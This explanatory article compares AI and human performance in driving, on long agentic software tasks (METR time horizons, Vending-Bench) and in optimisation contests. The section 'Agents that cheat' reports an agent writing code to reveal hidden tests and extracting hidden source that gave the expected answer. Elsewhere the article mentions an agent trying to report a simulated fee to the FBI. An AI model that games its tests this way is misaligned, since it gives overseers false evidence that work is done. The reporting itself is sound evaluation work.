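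IIHS based its human baseline on the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, where dense traffic probably leads to more crashes. The baseline may therefore understate Waymo's advantage there. Still, the two analyses' human baselines for the same city differ fivefold, which is reason to treat any precise percentage with caution. The analyses agree much more closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, which IIHS puts at 81%.

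### Attention, sensors, caution or sobriety

The human crash rates in these comparisons include drivers who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. In an explanation of its methods, Waymo points out that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so no crash rate exists for such drivers.

As a rough estimate based on the 2020 IIHS study, attention, perception and sobriety together explain about half of Waymo's 68% advantage. If alert, sober drivers with good perception avoided a third of today's crashes, their crash rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 53% lower.

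The estimate could be too low or too high. Many crashes have several causes, and an alert driver would have avoided some that the study did not attribute to perception alone. But the third also includes crashes in which an attentive driver couldn't see the hazard, and preventing those would take better sensors rather than better attention. Attention and sobriety would have to prevent 68% of human crashes to explain the whole advantage, and that figure seems too high. Some of the advantage probably comes from caution, since software can keep to a safe speed and leave a long gap to the car ahead on every trip.

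The effect of sensors is harder to separate from the effect of attention. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone aren't enough. Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. A person with perfect concentration can look in only one direction at a time, whereas the car monitors every direction at once. This might explain much of the 96% reduction at intersections, where hazards come from several sides.

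TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage by time of day, so it is unclear whether Waymo's sensors perform worse in the dark or its taxis do more of their driving at night.

### A simulated driver who never looks away

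Waymo has tried to isolate the effect of attention with simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software or with a model of a sober person who is always watching the danger. They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

The Robot Report explains that NIEON's reaction time is measured from when the situation becomes surprising and depends on how events develop. A second model then chooses the evasive manoeuvre. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the simulated crashes, according to TechYes' *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver*. Waymo (2022) reports that its own software avoided more crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury further.

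No real person can match NIEON, because everyone looks away sometimes. The result therefore suggests that Waymo's software has an advantage beyond attention and sobriety, at least in the last seconds before a crash. This extra advantage seems smaller than the benefit of attention, since NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and left only 37.5% for any driver to improve on.

Both conclusions need caution. The sample contained only fatal crashes, in which the original drivers had by definition failed, so almost any replacement driver would avoid some of them. Waymo also built both the software and the human model.

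*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), the published version of the study, distinguishes avoiding dangerous situations from responding to them, and tests only the response. Until the moment of danger, NIEON drives exactly as Waymo's software does, so the simulations don't measure any advantage the software may have over NIEON in avoiding danger. If the software approached a junction more slowly than the original driver, NIEON did too, so some of NIEON's 62.5% may come from Waymo's caution.

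### What the crash rates leave out

The results apply to Waymo in places it has prepared for. Its cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the cities in these comparisons get little snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars drove more on slow streets. Waymo has since recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Because the cars run the same software, one fault can affect the whole fleet.

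Waymo's staff assist its cars remotely, and the federal crash data do not distinguish between advising a car and controlling it remotely. The comparison is therefore between human drivers and a system that can get help from a human.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle, so fewer people were at risk. This is a real benefit if the number of cars on the road stays the same, but empty cars that add to traffic could cancel it.

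Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but it published no mileage. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS*. Human drivers would have one or two crashes over that distance, too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

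None of the published crash rates is broken down by hours on the road. They show that the software is more accurate than average drivers, with fewer crashes per mile. It's reasonable to infer that it also has more endurance, because it does not tire, but a direct test would compare crash rates in the first and eighth hours of a shift for both people and machines.

### People who supervise the automation

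Most automated driving systems that the public can buy, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, are Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches and must be ready to take over. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising can weaken people's attention, and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

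Supervising an automated car resembles Mackworth's radar watch more closely than ordinary driving does, because the driver waits for a rare signal that something has gone wrong instead of steering. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. More reliable automation can therefore lead its supervisor to miss a larger share of failures. If a car needs correcting once every 1,000 miles, a driver travelling at 50 miles per hour waits an average of 20 hours between corrections. In a car ten times as reliable, the average wait is 200 hours.

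Suppose this improvement raises the share of failures that the driver misses from 5% to 20%. Over 10,000 miles, the first car fails ten times and the driver misses 0.5 failures on average. The better car fails once and the driver misses 0.2 on average. Making the car ten times as reliable therefore makes the car and driver together only 2.5 times as safe.

The remedies from Mackworth's experiments are hard to use in a moving car. A half-hour break means stopping, and a system that rarely fails gives its supervisor little feedback. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to remain vigilant under these conditions, and that they struggle to take over immediately. People still tend to hold the driver primarily responsible when such a car crashes.

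## Long software projects: sustained attention over days of work

An AI agent's ten-thousandth step runs through the same network as its first, so it has no equivalent of the fading attention that Mackworth measured in his volunteers. But a software project that lasts days also requires an agent to keep track of what it has tried and to catch its mistakes before building on them. Agents have been much less reliable at this than at any single step.

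### How an agent loses track

A language model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. If an agent has a window of one million tokens, and each step, such as reading a file or running a test, adds 2,000, the window is full after 500 steps. Agents usually deal with this by replacing older text with a summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later. If each summary kept 95% of the details that the project still needed, ten successive summaries would keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

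Models can also fail to use information that is still inside the window. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied its position. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth, which was lower than the 56% it scored with no documents. Newer models are much better at this, but *Context Rot* (2025), by the database company Chroma, tested 18 more recent models and found that they still became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

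Small error rates also add up over a long task. If one mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, then:

steps completed with 50% probability = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing one of 693 steps, so an improvement that hardly shows on a short test lets the agent handle tasks ten times longer.

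Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and also show that mistakes are not independent. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell over time, even though the task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

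To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more mistakes. This is plausible for a system trained to continue text, because the most natural continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Larger models were just as prone to this effect. Reasoning models largely avoided it, and the best one at the time, a version of GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

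### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can stay coherent over a much longer period. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a $2 daily fee. Each day's tasks are simple, but a full run can use more than 20 million tokens.

The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end of its runs, compared with $844 for the human baseline. That baseline was a single run by one person, so it is weak evidence of how well people can do. The agent was also inconsistent, and its worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. Failures often began with a small error, such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived, and the agent never recovered. In one run, Claude declared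 the business closed, found that the daily fee was still being charged and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the moment the context window filled up. Forgetting therefore can't fully explain the failures, which look more like the compounding errors that Sinha and colleagues produced deliberately.

Later agents have done much better. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, scores an agent by its bank balance after a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, up from about $5,000 for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Both were far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

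### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced the best-known measure of how well AI agents perform on longer tasks, called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

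1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. Where nobody has a usable time, METR estimates one.
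3. Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

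Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, about 80% for a 72-minute task and about 30% for a 48-hour task. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. People often misread them as how long the agent can work alone. The agent is typically several times faster on tasks that it completes, an advantage the horizon doesn't capture. An agent could also run for a week without finishing a task that takes a person an hour.

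Many short tasks done in a row also don't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who understands the earlier ones.

The professionals who set the human baseline are new to the code, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had worked on the same project for years might finish a "two-hour" task far sooner, so an agent with a two-hour horizon could fail at work that takes this person well under two hours.

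### From minutes to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
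| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because few tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

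METR therefore built a harder suite, with more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

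At the new estimate of one doubling about every 110 days, the horizon grows about tenfold each year. METR's first estimate, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or about a 3.3-fold increase a year. The January estimate, for models since 2023, was a doubling every 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. The new estimate is at the fast end of that range, so the harder tasks have not revealed a slowdown.

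### How firm the numbers are

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. At the current pace, that error would change the date at which models reached a given horizon by only a little over four months.

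Counting people's failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that four people failed and a fifth finished in three hours counts as three hours long. Most people would presumably need longer, so an agent that solves it should get credit for a longer task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time might change as well.

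Other corrections lower the horizons. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated most. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The concern is greater for the November suite, because most of its human times are estimates.

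The logistic curve can give a better agent a lower score. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when agents occasionally fail them, the fitted curve becomes flatter. When the analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

According to the same analysis, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Most of METR's tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and they reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 was generally strong.

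The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model whose horizon rose from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

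### Agents that cheat

A program that marks work automatically can only check what its author thought to check. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the agent's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it noted that the prompts in that software can also affect the rate.

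Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 57% if it discards those attempts and 70% if it counts them as successes. The 50% horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. None of the rules is obviously right, because the agent might have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, or it might have cheated because it couldn't solve them.

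In real projects, the same behaviour produces code that passes its tests by exploiting them but doesn't do its job. Whoever commissioned the code may not find out until much later.

### From 50% to 99% reliability

Few employers would accept a programmer who fails half the time. A simple model for estimating horizons at higher reliability, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, treats failure like radioactive decay. The agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of the task, so:

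chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Solving for the length of task at success rate p gives:

horizon at p = h × log₂(1 ÷ p)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its risk of failure is about 1.7% per hour of task. Its horizon is 12.9 hours for 80% success (40 × log₂ 1.25) and about 35 minutes for 99% success (40 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99)). The agent could therefore be trusted almost completely only with tasks that take a person about half an hour.

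METR's results suggest a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the constant-risk model, which puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% one. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found it to be about a fifth. For Opus 4.6, the standard fit gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, roughly a tenth as long. The table applies these ratios to a 40-hour horizon, using METR's logistic curve for the last two rows.

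| Assumption | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk per hour | 40 hours | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one | 40 hours | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% one | 40 hours | 4 hours | 70 seconds |

The values in the last column differ enormously, and nobody has the data to choose between them. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable. If 2% of the tasks were broken, an agent that never made a mistake would appear to fail 2% of the time.

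Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons comes from the measurement. Errors in the human completion times flatten the success curve, and so do occasional failures on trivial tasks. With failures on tasks under 15 minutes removed, Opus 4.6's horizon was nine hours at 50% and a little over two hours at 80%. That 80% figure is much closer to the 2.9 hours predicted by constant risk.

Results from repeated attempts at the same task are harder to reconcile with constant risk. When METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it also looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were random and could happen in any hour, then with six attempts per task, only 3% to 7% of tasks would have had all successes or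 all failures, rather than about two-thirds.

So GPT-5's failures depended much more on which task it faced than on how long it had been at risk of failing. Length matters partly because a longer task is more likely to contain something the agent can't do. This limits how much a user can gain by retrying. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time, and on a verifiable task the user could keep the one that passed. But if the agent can never solve a third of the tasks, repeated attempts cannot raise the share it solves above two-thirds.

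### Horizons on everyday work

METR's older tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and don't involve other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the same gap at OpenAI, whose models did worse on work that employees gave them than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) estimates the size of the gap from OpenAI and Google figures. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives the same models horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours,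 which are 33 and 41 times as long.

These ratios probably overstate the difference. The long horizons are conversions from Epoch AI's general index of model ability, not measurements of those models on METR's tasks. Some of the work may also have been impossible as the employees described it, an objection that Naam addresses. A person would fail impossible tasks too, so an agent's 80% horizon on such a mixture could be very short even if it matched the employees. A fair comparison would give people the same requests and record how often they succeed. Still, even a several-fold overstatement would leave a large gap, and Epoch AI's own test points the same way: none of six leading models met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

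### Tasks that need judgement

Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where the right answer may not be clear for years. METR's November update therefore included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged whether they would use them and considered none of them useful.

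The models are getting closer, however. According to Newsroom America, METR rated designs from newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". These are broad grades on a few tasks, so they are not enough to estimate a doubling time like the one for software.

Models also trailed people at scoring philosophical arguments. These arguments have no answer key, so a scorer has to decide whether an objection really damages the argument or only sounds as if it does. In September, METR (2026) had included a similar exercise, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, among its five tests of Opus 5.5.

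Research at Anthropic found a comparable weakness in judging research plans. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The comparison used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would pick it in 77%. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten percentage points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing.

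The 77% may slightly overstate how well people do, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers agreed. Their measure also can't detect a model with better judgement than the researchers, because preferring a proposal they had wrongly dismissed would count as an error. To show that an AI had better research judgement, someone would have to carry out both proposals and compare the results, which could take months for each pair.

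## Optimisation: searching for better algorithms, schedules and proofs

Optimisation depends on comparing candidate solutions quickly. A computer can tell in less than a millisecond which of two delivery routes is shorter, whereas finding out which of two research proposals is better can take months. A program that can score candidates can try thousands of them and keep the best, and language models have become good at producing candidates worth trying. AI now beats the best human programmers in optimisation contests and has found algorithms that specialists had sought for decades.

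### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write programs and an evaluator to test them. The user starts it off with instructions, a simple example program and the evaluator, which is itself a program that returns a score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper on one application, describes a cycle with four steps:

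1. The system puts some of its best programs so far into a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions of them.
2. The evaluator compiles and runs each new program and scores the result.
3. The system keeps the correct programs with the highest scores.
4. It also preserves some variety, for example by running several separate populations of programs, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

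The language model itself stays the same throughout. The progress accumulates in the stored programs, which become better starting points for the next round.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that output one directly. For example, if the task is to spread 50 points over a sphere so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible, a program might nudge the points and keep the changes that help. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. One slow request to a language model could therefore lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

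AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in AI. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

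Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds on larger matrices, because the method also works on blocks within blocks. A 4,096×4,096 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times over, so the new method needs (48/49)⁶, or 88%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) continues that work.

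In Google's data centres, a program called Borg decides which machine runs which job. A machine with no free memory cannot accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so matching jobs to machines well saves hardware. AlphaEvolve found a simple matching rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up one step in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1%. That step must have taken about 5% of the total, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that.

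### What AlphaEvolve beats

The human baseline for these results is the best solution that anyone had published or put into use. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record.

Matching a record is impressive when specialists have worked on a problem for decades, but some problems had received much less attention. Georgiev and colleagues, who tested 67 problems, think experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. The clearer advantage was in throughput, as they typically needed only a few hours to set up a problem. For one of the easier problems, they beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of requests to a cheap language model.

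Expert advice still made a large difference. One geometric problem was to find the smallest set of points with a certain property. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the record. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. These results therefore partly measure people working with AI, just as the MASAI trial measured radiologists using it.

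Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update after a year of use, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4% over an already heavily optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year, so this is good evidence of better routing, but on a rather small operation.

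### Why automatic checking helps

A search can succeed even when most proposals fail, provided a checker reliably identifies the good ones. If only one proposal in 1,000 improves on the current best solution, a program that tests 5,000 independent proposals has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of finding at least one improvement. The chance is much lower if the proposals are all variations on the same bad idea, which is why AlphaEvolve preserves variety among its proposals. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker language model sometimes helped because its ideas were different.

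Checking also improves the language models themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the answers, and training uses the scores to adjust the model. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, giving each right attempt a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. It then makes the choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

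If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the average and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing. Training therefore works best on problems that the model can solve some of the time, and as the model improves, it can learn from harder ones. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems, so it can outperform the people who wrote them.

A program can mark an attempt at a programming task in seconds, so a company can have millions of attempts marked. It cannot do this for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. AI is therefore likely to exceed people soonest on tasks that a program can mark, whether or not people find them hard.

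### Optimisation contests

In a heuristic programming contest, everyone writes a program for the same optimisation problem. The problem is too hard for anyone to find a perfect solution in the time available, so the highest score wins. These contests allow unusually direct comparisons between people and AI, because both get the same task, deadline and scoring.

AI entries improved quickly in contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Tokyo company's agent came 21st in a field of about 1,000 in May 2025. In July an OpenAI model entered the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour, which invites only the best contestants. It led for most of the ten-hour contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won.

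Psyho scored 1.812 trillion points and OpenAI's model 1.655 trillion, a margin of 9.5%, according to GovTech. The margin is a poor measure of relative skill, because points depend on the problem and a small improvement near the top can take hours. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that Psyho, a former OpenAI employee, had hardly slept during three days of competitions, so endurance may also have mattered.

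Sakana AI's agent won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest in December 2025, ahead of 804 people. The problem was to plan a factory in which some machines produced apples and others produced more machines. The agent began with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step. It then used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to help the search escape dead ends. Its most useful changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once.

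Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly because the greedy part needed insight from experiments. Nochide thought people still did better on that part, and attributed the agent's win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error. Over four hours, the agent made 4,773 requests to language models and cost about $1,300, or $325 an hour, so its solution was better than people's but not necessarily cheaper. Sakana AI also notes that the agent's rating across all its contests ranked it only 66th among active contestants.

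The 2026 World Tour final was much less close. The heuristic division lasted two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* specifies one problem, at least five minutes between submissions and no submissions overnight. The organisers chose a problem they hoped would favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Psyho guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

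The next day OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division, in which contestants find exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that no human contestant solved, and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best of the 12 people. It needed about three hours for one of the hardest problems, after several failed attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division.

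These results establish that AI outperforms the best individuals on hard, well-specified programming problems over a day or two. If Psyho's guess is right, a longer deadline or a team might have closed the gap in the heuristic division. AtCoder also supplied the problem and the scoring, whereas a company that wants a better delivery schedule has to decide for itself how to weigh fuel against late parcels and drivers' hours.

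### People and AI working on the same script

METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements, has also tested how much a better AI model helps a researcher. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training for a particular purpose. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and used a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

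Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey of how much faster people feel. But both groups had AI, so the result doesn't show how people or AI would do alone. It also comes from one task with a clear score, and a whole research project would speed up by less if its other parts took as long as before.

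Cost gives another way to compare people with AI. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent at improving something. It tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% cut in training time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the training time would take 69 such cuts (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5) and cost about $172,000 if the cost of each cut stayed constant. That cost would probably rise, because people tend to find the easy improvements first.

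The Decoder reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often did simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks became harder. An agent can therefore be a better choice than a person for the first $1,000 of work but a worse one for the next $100,000. This can change quickly. OpenAI's model lost its lead during AtCoder's ten-hour final in 2025, but a year later its successor won over two days.

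### Proof as a search

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps or from accepted assumptions. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so finding a proof becomes a search for a chain that passes this check. If each of 20 steps had ten plausible options, there would be 10²⁰ chains to try. A model that narrowed the options to two per step would leave 2²⁰ chains, or about a million, which a computer can easily test.

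Proofs are harder to search for than delivery routes because partial progress is harder to measure. A route that is 5% shorter is clearly better, but a proof with one invalid step may be nearly right or completely hopeless. AlphaEvolve needs a score it can improve gradually, so it searches for mathematical objects, such as arrangements of spheres, rather than general proofs. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues gave a construction from AlphaEvolve to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which proved that it worked. A third Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean. The proof for a four-dimensional version of the problem was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

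In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They reported solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried, or 9.3%. The percentage is approximate because TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups of results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

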